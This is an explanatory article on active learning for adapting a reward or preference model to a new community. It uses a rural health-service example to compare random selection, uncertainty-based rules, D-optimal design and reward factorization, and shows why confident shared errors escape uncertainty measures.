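# Choosing which local examples to label when adapting a preference model to a new community

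## The problem: a model fitted to other people and a small budget of local judgments

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two or more responses people will prefer. Developers of AI assistants build one by showing people a prompt with two candidate replies, asking which reply is better, and fitting the model to many thousands of answers. A preference model whose scores are used to train a language model is usually called a reward model. The people who gave the answers are the source population. A problem arises when a developer applies the finished model to a new community, whose members gave none of those answers. The developer can rarely collect another hundred thousand answers from the new community but may be able to collect a few hundred, so someone has to choose which comparisons its members will judge.

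In what follows, a situation is one prompt together with its candidate responses, and a judgment is one person's answer on one situation.

### What the scores mean

Most preference models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each response y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

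P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A leads by one point, 0.88 if A leads by two, and 0.95 if A leads by three. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard way to find the scores, maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to make the judgments people gave as probable as possible. Each judgment carries a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person picked. If the model gives A a probability of 0.88, a person who picks A adds a penalty of 0.13, and a person who picks B adds 2.13. Picking B also changes the score gap about seven times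 as much as picking A, so a judgment that contradicts a confident prediction moves the model much more than one that agrees with it.

The formula gives each response one score, the same for everybody. A probability of 0.88 could mean that 88 people in 100 prefer A, or that each person picks A 88 times in 100. The first reading is the useful one for work with a community. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call the corresponding aim distributional pluralism, which means that the model should match how often each answer occurs in a stated group of people.

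Developers use the scores in two main ways, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. In one, a language model writes several replies (16 in their experiment) and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. In the other, the scores act as the reward in reinforcement learning, which gradually shifts the language model towards replies that score well. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, whatever the exact numbers. Suppose the model predicts a share of 0.88 for A, so the system picks A. If the true share is 0.75, A is still the reply most people prefer, but if it is 0.35, most people prefer the other reply.

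### Two ways a community can differ

Suppose a health-information assistant works well in the cities whose residents supplied the judgments for its preference model, and a health service wants to offer it in a rural district. The service has gathered a pool of 5,000 situations from the district, each a prompt with two candidate responses, and nobody local has judged any of them. Sixty residents have agreed to help, and the budget covers 600 judgments, ten per resident. The source model, which is the preference model before any local judgments are added, can already score all 5,000 pairs. The service wants to know where those scores are wrong.

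One possibility is that the district raises different situations. For example, a farmer writes that sheep dip has splashed into his eyes. City users hardly ever ask about this, so the source model has little data on it and may rank the two replies poorly. If city people would judge those replies just as farmers do, the difference is what *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls covariate shift: the inputs turn up in different proportions, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The source model is still as good as it was on everything the cities asked about often, and city people's judgments on the sheep dip question would fill the gap as well as local ones.

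The other possibility is that the district judges the same situation differently. Someone writes that they have had a cough for three weeks. Reply A tells them to book an appointment this week. Reply B explains which signs make the trip urgent and suggests phoning a nurse first. Both are medically sound. The source model scores A two points higher than B, so it predicts that 88% of people will prefer A, which is correct in the cities. In the district, where the clinic is a ninety-minute drive away, only 35% prefer A. The discrepancy is the share of the community that prefers a response minus the share the source model predicts, which here is 0.35 − 0.88 = −0.53.

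The city data included many coughs, so the prediction was well supported, and more city data would only have strengthened it. The scores don't distinguish this pair from the hundreds of others at 0.88 on which the district agrees with the cities. Covariate shift cannot produce an error like this one. Under covariate shift, the probability of a judgment given the situation is the same in both places, so wherever the source model has learned that probability well for the cities, it has also learned it for the district, and it can err only where city data was sparse. When the probability itself differs, the model can be wrong in the district even where it is accurate in the cities.

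Values can have the same effect as practical matters such as distance to a clinic. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the message "I'm struggling with a loss", to which one group of users wants a reply that affirms their faith and another wants a secular one.

The line between the two kinds of difference depends partly on what the prompt records. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of an employment prediction model trained in West Virginia and applied in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, but the data left education out, so the same inputs appear to lead to different outcomes in the two states. The cough may be a similar case, since city people might also have chosen B if the prompt had mentioned the ninety-minute drive. The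 health service could therefore remove some discrepancies without using any local judgments, by adding the missing circumstance to the prompt and checking that the scores respond sensibly. But it would first have to know which circumstance was missing, and adding context would not resolve a difference over faith.

In real transfers, several kinds of difference occur together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) moved reward models between existing preference datasets and found that the datasets differed in their prompts, the style of their responses and the policy behind their labels, so the loss of accuracy could not be attributed to any single factor. *TPO* (2026) observes that preferences on a fixed prompt can also shift because people hold different views or because their feedback is noisy. When one resident picks B after the model confidently predicted A, the choice may be evidence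 of either.

### How far source models miss other groups

According to *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025), the default assumption in training is that a fixed set of collected preferences represents the users a model will later serve. Several studies have tested how well this assumption holds, nearly all by reusing existing data.

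Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score the answer options to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and from PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and people of many backgrounds. Elle converted each model's scores into a distribution over the options and compared it with the distribution of human respondents' answers, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). Against all PRISM respondents together, the best model reached 0.930 and the worst 0.732. The match depended more on the choice of model than on the choice of demographic group.

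On the American surveys, however, the same groups tended to be matched well or badly whichever reward model Elle used (mean rank correlation 0.67; a Friedman test for differences between groups gave 295.7, p < 0.001). A developer who swaps one off-the-shelf reward model for another may therefore improve the overall fit and still match the same groups worst. Elle also tried three styles of prompt that told the models whose view to take, but most models matched the target group better without them. For the rural district, a line such as "answer as a resident of a remote farming area" looks like a poor substitute for asking residents. Her data date mostly from the third quarter of 2024 and cover survey options rather than chat replies, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer models or to chat.

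Good scores on general benchmarks also don't show that a reward model will suit a new community. Zhang, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark covering ten cultures, in which a reward model must pick the one appropriate reply out of four. The best model averaged 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing, and questions about values were the hardest. Scores on a translated general-purpose benchmark did little to predict how well the reward models would serve on cultural tasks. However, language models wrote the "right" replies from cultural reference material, with human annotators checking samples, so the 76.5% measures knowledge of a culture more than agreement with what its members would choose.

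In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) studied real people's choices. They took PRISM comparisons from seven countries (Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada), trained two existing reward models on each country's data, and tested them on held-out participants. The figures below are the average percentages of comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the reply the person preferred. Guessing would give 50%.

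| Use of the country's data | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 58.55 | 62.55 |
| Train on all pairs | 62.12 | 62.86 |
| Weight the pairs | 61.13 | 63.01 |
| Filter and weight, tuned settings | 63.42 | 61.79 |
| Filter only | 46.87 | 39.11 |

The source models started low, and for Mexico the OpenAssistant model was barely above chance at 51.64%. Plain training on local data raised that to 60.93% but lowered the figure for South Africa from 64.06% to 61.80%, so local data does not guarantee improvement. With Tülu 3, the larger and newer of the two, the average gain from any version was under half a percentage point.

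The method, SCPO, combines filtering and weighting. The filter drops local pairs on which the source model already agrees with the person, since these teach it little. The weights then reduce the influence of pairs on which the source model disagrees strongly, because such an answer might be an outlier or a mistake. Filtering alone performed very badly, because a model that trains only on disagreements forgets what the two populations share. Combined with weighting, the filter helped the OpenAssistant model, whose accuracy was 63.73% when the filter selected 58% of the pairs and 60.26% when the same number were drawn at random and weighted the same way.

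So the pairs that contradict the source model seem to carry much of the useful information. But SCPO can identify them only after people have answered, and by then the health service would have used all 600 judgments. In the cough example, where the source model puts A two points ahead and most residents choose B, SCPO's default setting would also count each answer for B as e^(−2), or about 0.14, of a normal one. That is prudent if the strong disagreement is an error, but if it reflects the ninety-minute drive, the method gives little weight to what the service wanted to learn.

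### What a few hundred labels can do

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, worked with numbers much closer to a budget of 600 than PRISM's country samples, which were not assembled with that budget in mind. They took up to 500 labelled pairs of replies and recorded the language model's activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces when the model processes a text. They then fitted a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell the preferred reply from the rejected one by these activations. They used the probe to label some 50,000 further pairs and trained the language model on those labels.

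Their equal-budget test compares this with training directly on the same 500 pairs. For Qwen 3 14B, the largest of the five language models, a judge preferred the probe-trained version's replies in 47.0% of cases and the directly trained version's in 28.6%, with ties for the rest. The probe-trained version also had a clear lead for Llama 3.2 3B, 41.2% to 30.2%. The other three results were close, with the probe-trained version ahead for Llama 3.2 1B (33.8% to 30.4%) and Gemma 3 4B (38.0% to 37.6%) but slightly behind for Qwen 3 0.6B (27.6% to 30.4%). When direct training used 2,500 labels and the probe used 500, direct training did better for all five models.

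The test provides little evidence about any local community because the pairs came from HH-RLHF, a standard collection of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the judge was another language model.

The paper also reports a result on PRISM that bears directly on the choice of source model. In pretrained language models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or please raters, the activations for preferred and rejected PRISM replies had visibly different centres. In the aligned versions of the same models, which had been through that training, the gap was much smaller or absent. On standard datasets, alignment widened the gap. Galatolo and Beloucif take this as a sign that a model aligned to one population is a poor judge for another. The hypothesis is plausible, but the published evidence for PRISM is a plot for one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and the significance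 tests cover three standard datasets, not PRISM.

One experiment tested a specific group, PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa. The probe learned from 500 of the group's labels and then labelled all of PRISM, about 27,000 pairs. One model was trained on the probe's labels, and a rival was trained directly on every label the group had supplied. In six of eight configurations (seven according to the paper's text, but six in its table), the model trained on the probe's labels wrote replies closer to those the group had preferred. A text-embedding model measured closeness by similarity of wording and topic, and no young people in Africa read the replies.

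Together, this evidence suggests that a budget of 600 judgments is useful but far from large, and it leaves open which judgments to collect. Galatolo and Beloucif took 500 labelled pairs as given and studied how to get more out of them, rather than actively choosing which pairs to label.

### Choosing by rule or by lot

The health service could simply draw situations from the pool at random. Suppose the source model puts the district's majority on the wrong side in 400 of the 5,000 pairs. If each judgment goes to a different pair, a random draw of 600 will land on about 48 of those 400, and the other 552 judgments will mostly confirm what the model already predicted. (Whether to ask one person about each pair or several people about fewer pairs is a separate decision.)

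Active learning is the attempt to do better than 48. It runs in a loop:

1. Score every situation left in the pool with a selection rule, a formula that ranks situations by the expected value of a judgment on them.
2. Put the top-ranked situations to residents.
3. Refit the model with the new judgments.
4. Go back to the first step, until the budget is gone.

With 600 judgments, the service might run six rounds of 100. Random selection can use the same loop and differs only in how it picks situations in the first step. The most common selection rule picks the situations where the model is least certain of its prediction. Random selection takes almost no computation and samples each kind of situation roughly in proportion to its share of the pool. It also gives an unbiased estimate of how often the source model is wrong, which a deliberately chosen sample does not.

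Random selection is also a strong baseline. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with active selection on language models of up to seven billion parameters. The active method chose the prompts on which the language model's output was most uncertain, and from those the pairs with the widest gap in implied reward. Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following, it showed no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Its one clear benefit was with Gemma-2B, a fragile small model, where it avoided the collapse in general ability that random selection sometimes led to.

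Two features of that experiment limit how far its results apply to the district. Automated judges supplied all the labels, so wasting a question mattered little, whereas the health service can get only ten answers from each of sixty people but can easily use more computing time. The model also was not moved to a new community that might disagree with it, so the experiment's one selection rule, which was based on uncertainty, was not tested on confident errors about a new population.

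## What the model's own uncertainty shows and what it hides

Before anyone in the district has judged anything, the health service already has one clue to where its source model might fail, which is how unsure the model is of each prediction. The standard measure is predictive entropy. If the model gives response A a probability p, the entropy of that prediction, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

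Entropy peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. It is 0.53 bits when p is 0.88 and 0.29 bits when p is 0.95. A selection rule based on entropy therefore starts with the pairs whose p is closest to 0.5.

A model can predict 0.5 because the source data contains plenty of evenly split answers or because it contains hardly any answers at all, and the entropy is 1 bit either way. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026), which sketches how AI assistants might use uncertainty, borrows a distinction from research on predicting human movement between uncertainty that comes from insufficient knowledge and uncertainty that comes from variation in what people do. Further questions can reduce the first kind, but with the second they may never make the prediction more stable.

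### Four copies of one model

To tell the two apart, a developer can train an ensemble, which is several copies of the same preference model, each started from different random settings or trained on a different sample of the source data. The copies make similar predictions where the data are plentiful, but their predictions vary more where the data are thin because there is less to constrain them. This spread is called ensemble disagreement.

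Expected information gain turns this into a number that the service can compare across situations:

gain = H(average of the copies' predictions) − average of the copies' entropies

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the part that would remain even if the service knew which copy was right. The difference, or gain, is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about which copy is right. Researchers often call the rule that picks the example with the largest gain BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

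Suppose the service trains four copies of the preference model and looks at three situations from its pool. In the first, a man asks how to tell his family about a diagnosis. Reply A encourages him to do it soon, and reply B tells him to take his time. The second is the farmer's question about sheep dip in his eyes. In the third, a woman asks about a rash. The district has poor broadband, and reply A suggests a video consultation while reply B suggests a phone call.

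| Situation | Predictions for A | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Gain | District's true share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the family | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| Sheep dip | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 90% |
| Video call | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 20% |

The family question and the sheep dip question rank equally by entropy alone, but their gains differ because residents disagree about the family question and the copies already predict that split correctly.

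For the sheep dip question, the two copies at 0.9 and the two at 0.1 start with equal weight, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which pair to trust. Suppose a farmer picks A. The copies at 0.9 gave that answer nine times the probability that the copies at 0.1 did, so by Bayes' rule they now have 90% of the weight. The remaining uncertainty is H(0.9), or 0.47 bits, so the answer provides 0.53 bits of information. An answer of B would provide the same amount and give 90% of the weight to the other pair.

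Information gain and disagreement usually pick similar pairs, but they can differ when the predicted probabilities are near 0 or 1. Suppose that for one pair, two copies of the model give A a probability of 0.4 and two give it 0.6, while for another pair, two give A a probability of 0 and two give it 0.2. The spread is the same for both pairs, but the gain is 0.03 bits for the first and 0.11 bits for the second, because an answer of A on the second pair would completely rule out the copies at 0.

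### The error that every copy shares

On the video call question the discrepancy is 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70, but the gain is zero, so the selection rule ranks the question last. No answer can shift the weights, because every copy gave that answer the same probability. Twenty residents in a row could choose the phone call, and each of the four copies would still have a quarter of the weight. The calculation also relies on the model's own forecast of what people will answer, which puts the chance that a resident picks B at 10% when the real chance is 80%. If the service did ask, and refitted the model on the answer, a B would change the score gap nine times as much as an A, so the judgment would be very useful.

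Training a hundred copies wouldn't help. Each copy would use different random settings and a different sample of city residents, but city residents have good broadband and like video calls. If the copies agreed, that would show the data are enough to predict what city residents prefer, but people in the district may not share those preferences.

Any rule that uses only the copies' predictions has this limit, because it must rank two situations equally if their predictions are the same. As with the cough, finding the confident predictions that are wrong in the district requires answers from the district, such as those from a pilot.

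The same can happen when the copies predict 0.5. If city people divide evenly on the family question but 80% of the district prefer A, the copies still agree and the gain is still zero. A gain of zero therefore doesn't show that the community is divided. Ensemble disagreement does identify topics with little source data, such as the sheep dip. This is useful when the district raises unfamiliar topics, which is the covariate shift half of the problem.

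A rule that scores each situation separately can fill a whole round with near-duplicates, such as a hundred similar situations involving sheep dip. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a method, BAL-PM, that combines the uncertainty due to the preference model's lack of knowledge with the entropy of the whole set of prompts chosen so far. The entropy is measured in the language model's internal representation of the prompts and is high when they are spread out. The paper says the entropy term prevents redundant choices and reports that BAL-PM substantially reduced the amount of feedback needed. It also says the method relies heavily on the quality of the language model's representation. If that representation puts "ninety minutes from a clinic" and "round the corner from a clinic" in nearly the same place, the entropy term will not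 reflect the difference.

### What one answer can teach

Many selection rules do without several copies and work from the last layer of a single model. At that point the model has reduced each response to a list of numbers, its features φ, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y)

The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is p = σ(w·Δφ), where Δφ = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) is the difference between the two responses' features. Uncertainty about preferences is then uncertainty about the weights w.

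How much does one answer reveal about the weights? In maximum likelihood fitting, an answer pulls the weights by an amount proportional to (y − p)Δφ, where y is 1 if the person picks A and 0 if they pick B. If the weights are right, these pulls cancel out on average, and the size of their spread measures how well the answer can distinguish one set of weights from another. The variance of y is p(1 − p), so the spread is

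information in one answer = p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

Statisticians call this the Fisher information. The product ΔφΔφᵀ, a table with one row and one column per feature, records the directions in which the two responses differ. The information from separate answers adds up, and with many answers the inverse of the total approximates the remaining uncertainty about w.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.106 when p is 0.88 and 0.048 when p is 0.95. Labeling one-sided pairs adds little information, because everybody's answer is known in advance. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares them to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the strength of either. But a pair at 0.5 can be just as uninformative if the two replies differ only in features whose weights are already known.

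Suppose a model scores a reply on how fully it explains things and whether it sends the person to the clinic, with current weights of 1.0 and 0.5. Earlier answers have supplied 20 units of information about the explanation weight but only 2 about the clinic weight. The table compares three pairs the service could ask about next.

| Pair | Difference in explanation | Difference in clinic visit | Predicted p | Information about clinic weight | Determinant after one answer |
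|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same advice, one reply fuller | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 40.4 |
| A briefer, but sends to clinic | −0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 45.1 |
| A far fuller, and sends to clinic | 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.028 | 41.1 |

Nearly everyone will choose a reply that is far fuller and also sends the person to the clinic, because of its explanation. Labelling a pair where one reply recommends a clinic visit and the other gives a slightly fuller explanation provides about nine times as much information about the clinic weight. The last column shows the determinant of the total information, which starts at 20 × 2 = 40. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. D-optimal design chooses the pairs that make the determinant largest, and in this example it picks the trade-off pair.

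If the developer already knows which features the earlier data taught badly, the starting figures of 20 and 2 can reflect that. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tried this with robots that learn a task from people. People teaching a robot attend to some features of the task and neglect others, and the teaching data show which. Using this information to select questions improved on standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% in simulation when there were few questions. A user study also found a significant improvement, which was larger when the robot explained to people what to attend to in the comparison.

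### Tests of the rules

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on data generated by three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), using prompts from two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, they drew 500 prompts from a training set of 40,000 with ten responses each, used the method to select 125 to 1,000 pairs of responses, obtained labels for those pairs and retrained a small network on top of fixed text representations. They then tested how well the network ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 new prompts, and how good its top-ranked response was.

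Two versions of D-optimal design gave the best rankings and the best top choices, and their results varied least between runs. One of them also counted the information from earlier rounds. Choosing by entropy alone did worse, as did BatchBALD, which applies expected information gain to whole batches. The D-optimal rules did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, and retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes.

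Existing reward models supplied all the labels in place of people. That makes the experiment a fair test of how fast the network learns one fixed set of preferences from scratch under each rule. The network didn't start with confident predictions learned from another population, so an error like the one on the video call question was very unlikely.

D-optimal design tries to reduce uncertainty about all the weights. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this is more than a preference model needs, if the aim is to know which of two replies people prefer. Suppose the score gap for one pair is 1.5, give or take 1.0, and for another it is 0.2, give or take 0.5. The uncertainty is larger for the pair at 1.5, but its whole range lies above zero, so A is the preferred reply in any case. The pair at 0.2 could go either way. Their selection rule subtracts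 the size of the estimated gap from the width of the uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty = width − |estimated score gap|

This gives 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 for one pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the other, so the rule selects the narrower but undecided pair. Zhao and Jun show how much this can reduce the number of answers needed, using an artificial case of d unrelated pairs in which one has a small score gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule based only on widths keeps spreading questions evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With 15 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,500 answers compared with 115.

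They tested the rule on recorded human choices from HH-RLHF. A frozen Gemma 2 model supplied the features, and the program chose 50 pairs at a time, updating only the weights. Over 50 runs, the rule was consistently more accurate on held-out pairs than five alternatives. D-optimal design was accurate early on but then improved little. Choosing the pairs with predicted probabilities nearest 0.5 started slowly but eventually came close to the new rule. The health service's 600 judgments would fill only twelve batches of this size, so early accuracy may matter more to it than final accuracy. The trained models also chose the best of eight replies, with two other reward models as judges. On this test, the rule's advantage over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

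A synthetic test shows that choosing pairs by uncertainty alone can work very badly. Of the 100 pairs in the pool, each described by 15 features, 60 were easy, with large gaps, and 40 were close calls that all differed from the true preferences along one shared direction. The rule that picks pairs nearest 0.5 chose the close calls. Those labels gave a lot of information about that one direction but left the uncertainty on many easy pairs wide. By Zhao and Jun's measure, which counts the pairs whose preferred reply is clear beyond the estimated uncertainty, the rule did far worse than every other method. The test ran to 20,000 labels, far more than a local project will ever collect.

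Two assumptions behind the theory matter for the district. Zhao and Jun assume that some set of weights on the given features produces the true probabilities, which rules out a community that cares about something the features omit. They also aim to get every pair right, including near-ties. A score gap of 0.1 corresponds to a split of 52.5% to 47.5%. Settling such a pair takes many answers, and the service would gain little because almost as many residents prefer one reply as the other.

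### Placing a community among known patterns

The copies in an ensemble represent different guesses about one population, but a developer can instead build a model whose alternatives are different kinds of people. Suppose city people split evenly on how to tell the family about a diagnosis because one group chooses A with probability 0.9 and an equally large group chooses it with probability 0.1. In an ordinary ensemble, every copy learns the average of 0.5, so the calculated gain from a label is zero. If the model keeps the groups separate and the district is equally likely to resemble either, one local answer is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information. Situations that divide city people can therefore be among the best to ask about, because local answers help show which group the district resembles.

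*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this idea for language models. Poddar and colleagues observe that a single-score model, trained on some users who want detail and others who want brevity, rates both kinds of reply about equally. Their method adds a hidden variable z for each user. One network takes a handful of the user's choices and outputs a range of plausible values for z, and the reward model uses z as an extra input. A wider range means more uncertainty about the user, and the system picks questions to narrow it. In simulated control tasks, the method adapted to a user with significantly fewer queries when it chose them this way. In language tasks, the reward models predicted divergent preferences more accurately than earlier approaches.

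Reward factorization makes the same idea linear, so the formulas for w and Δφ apply directly. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn a small number of base functions from many users' judgments on the same pairs. Each function scores replies on one pattern of preference, such as formal versus informal or brief versus elaborate. The method represents a new user as a set of weights on these functions. Because the functions are already fixed, even a few answers help considerably. With 40 answers per user, using more than about six functions brought little further benefit.

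The program chooses questions using the same information table. It adds up the information from the answers so far, finds the direction in which the weights are least certain, and has a language model write two replies that differ in that direction. The rule applies the factor p(1 − p) to past answers but not to the candidate pair, so it doesn't specifically avoid one-sided comparisons. Even so, the model predicted preferences as accurately with 15 chosen questions as with more than 40 random ones.

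The users in that comparison were mostly simulated. One dataset had 84 invented users, each with two traits (a taste for long or short replies, for instance), and a language model answered for them. The other was PRISM, but the comparison needed many users' views on the same replies, which PRISM doesn't contain, so Shenfeld and colleagues generated them with a language model. They also ran a study with 28 volunteers. The program learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices, and the volunteer then compared 15 personalised replies with GPT-4o's standard ones. The volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This supports the factorized model, but the study didn't test the choice of questions because it had no group that answered random ones.

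For the health service, w would describe the whole district, although the method is meant for a single user and each of the sixty residents may have different weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier factorization methods for representing a user's weights as a single point with no measure of confidence. Shenfeld and colleagues do compute such a measure to choose their questions, but their final scores use only the best estimate of w.

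*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimated weights and their uncertainty for invented readers of fiction. The "Literary" reader gave more weight to elegance and imagery, and the "Librarian" to coherence and the avoidance of purple prose. Readers with lower average uncertainty tended to have higher win rates in some combinations of task and budget, but not in all.

### When the difference lies outside the patterns

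All these methods describe the community as a combination of patterns from the source population. The 2026 factorization paper uses weights that are never negative and add up to one, so each user is a blend of the known patterns. If every known pattern puts the video call at 0.9, every blend does too, and the model can't reach the district's 20% however many answers the service collects. Shenfeld and colleagues' version leaves the weights unrestricted, so the model can reverse a pattern, but it then reverses it for every pair on which that pattern matters.

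Suppose a model describes replies by a single feature, how fully they explain things, while people in the district care about avoiding the ninety-minute drive. In the cough example, 65% choose reply B, which gives the fuller explanation and also spares people the trip. The model can attribute that choice only to a preference for fuller explanations. In another pair, the fuller reply sends the person to the clinic and the shorter one suggests a phone call. The model predicts that 65% will choose the fuller reply, but 35% do.

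Asking about both kinds of pair would not expose the mistake. Suppose the service collects 50 answers on pairs like the cough and 50 on pairs of the opposite kind. The fuller reply wins 65% of the time in one half and 35% in the other, so the fitted weight is zero and the model predicts an even split everywhere. The information has grown to 100 × 0.25 = 25 units, which puts the standard error of the weight at 0.2. The model now indicates, with little stated uncertainty, that the district has no preference between the replies, although 65% of residents consistently prefer to stay at home. Fisher information depends on the features and the predicted probabilities, not on how well the model fits the answers, so the stated uncertainty shrinks as answers accumulate, whether or not the model is right.

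*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) presents a method that describes a person as one of a set of personas and asks the questions that most reduce the entropy of its predictions on a list of target questions. One comparison condition asks every available question. The paper treats this condition as an upper limit on the information available, but not necessarily on accuracy, because the personas may be wrong.

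### Four labels for Nigeria

Despite these limits, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found that a few labels on the questions where a model was least certain about a country improved its predictions far more than the same number of labels on random questions.

The task was to predict the most common answer in each of 13 countries to survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, begins without human labels. A pretrained language model (Llama 3.1 70B) receives a random set of answers for, say, Nigeria. A search program then repeatedly changes the answers, looking for the set in which each answer is easiest for the model to predict from all the others. A chat model receives the finished set as examples in its prompt and predicts Nigeria's answers to new questions.

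Averaged over the 13 countries, this approach was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples included the true survey answers and 63.9% when the chat model was given only the country's name. But it brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy fell for Brazil.

Mahbub and colleagues next took the three countries on which the method had done worst: Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. They divided the questions into four parts for cross-validation. In each part they found the question whose answer was hardest to predict from the rest, replaced the model's answer with the true one and ran the search again with that answer fixed. This used four labels per country. For comparison, they used four labels on random questions, and four on the questions where the chat model was least confident in its prediction, which is the usual form of active learning. The table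 gives the accuracy on test questions.

| How the four questions were chosen | Nigeria | Indonesia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer fits the others least | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Chat model least confident | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| At random | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The margin for Nigeria is very large for four labels, and there are reasons to be careful with it. The "human" labels were stored survey results rather than answers collected for the experiment. Every run used the same random seed, but a search that starts from random answers can give different results with different seeds. The three countries were the worst of thirteen, and the other ten showed no significant change. The paper describes Nigeria's improvement as more than thirty points from a roughly even start, which doesn't fit a final accuracy of 70%. It also presents the method as helping populations underrepresented in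 the training text, but Britain is unlikely to be one of them.

Uncertainty can't find confident errors, and it worked here partly because of the model's training. The video call error was invisible because every copy had been trained only on data from city residents. Llama 3.1 was trained on text by and about people in many countries, including Nigeria. It probably contained something close to the right pattern of Nigerian opinion but hadn't settled on it. In that case, Nigeria was more like the sheep dip question, where the model already contained several plausible answers and a few labels were enough to choose between them.

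The measure of uncertainty also differed. The chat model's confidence concerns each question by itself, and choosing questions by it did no better for Nigeria than choosing at random. Mahbub and colleagues' measure is based on how well an answer fits everything else the model has inferred about the same country, so it can catch confident errors, but only those that contradict the other answers. Each label also affected more than one answer, because the search then adjusted all the others to fit it. For Nigeria, 92% of the inferred answers ended up correct, compared with 79% after random labels. This explanation fits Indonesia less well. Random labels left more of the inferred answers correct there (81% against 75%), yet led to worse predictions on new questions.

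Comparing a model's answers with one another does not reveal errors that are consistent. Mahbub and colleagues acknowledge that the training text may give a biased or incomplete picture of some populations, particularly where few people are online, and may underrepresent the majority views within them. In the rural district, their method might catch the error about the cough. If the training text covered remote places well enough for the model to infer that residents prefer phone advice for a bad back or a repeat prescription, "book an appointment this week" will conflict with its other answers and be flagged for checking. If the model has instead inferred that country people, like city people, want to see a doctor promptly about everything, its answers will all agree and the cough will not be flagged.

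## Drawing the pilot: local situations and responses that really differ

The service can find the errors on the cough and the video call only if residents judge those situations or similar ones. It therefore starts with a pilot, a small batch of local judgments collected before it decides how to use the rest. In the example, 40 situations go to three residents each. This uses 120 of the 600 judgments, two from each resident.

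Even three answers are enough to raise a suspicion that the source model is wrong about the district. If 88% of residents preferred reply A to the cough, as the model predicts, at least two of three residents would pick B only 4% of the time. With the district's real share of 35% preferring A, this happens 72% of the time.

### Why uncertainty is a poor guide at the start

Selecting by entropy would leave both the cough and the video call out of the pilot, whereas a random draw gives every pair the same chance of being included. If the source model is wrong about the majority's preference on 400 of the 5,000 pairs, a random sample of 40 will include about three of those pairs on average, with only a 3.5% chance of including none.

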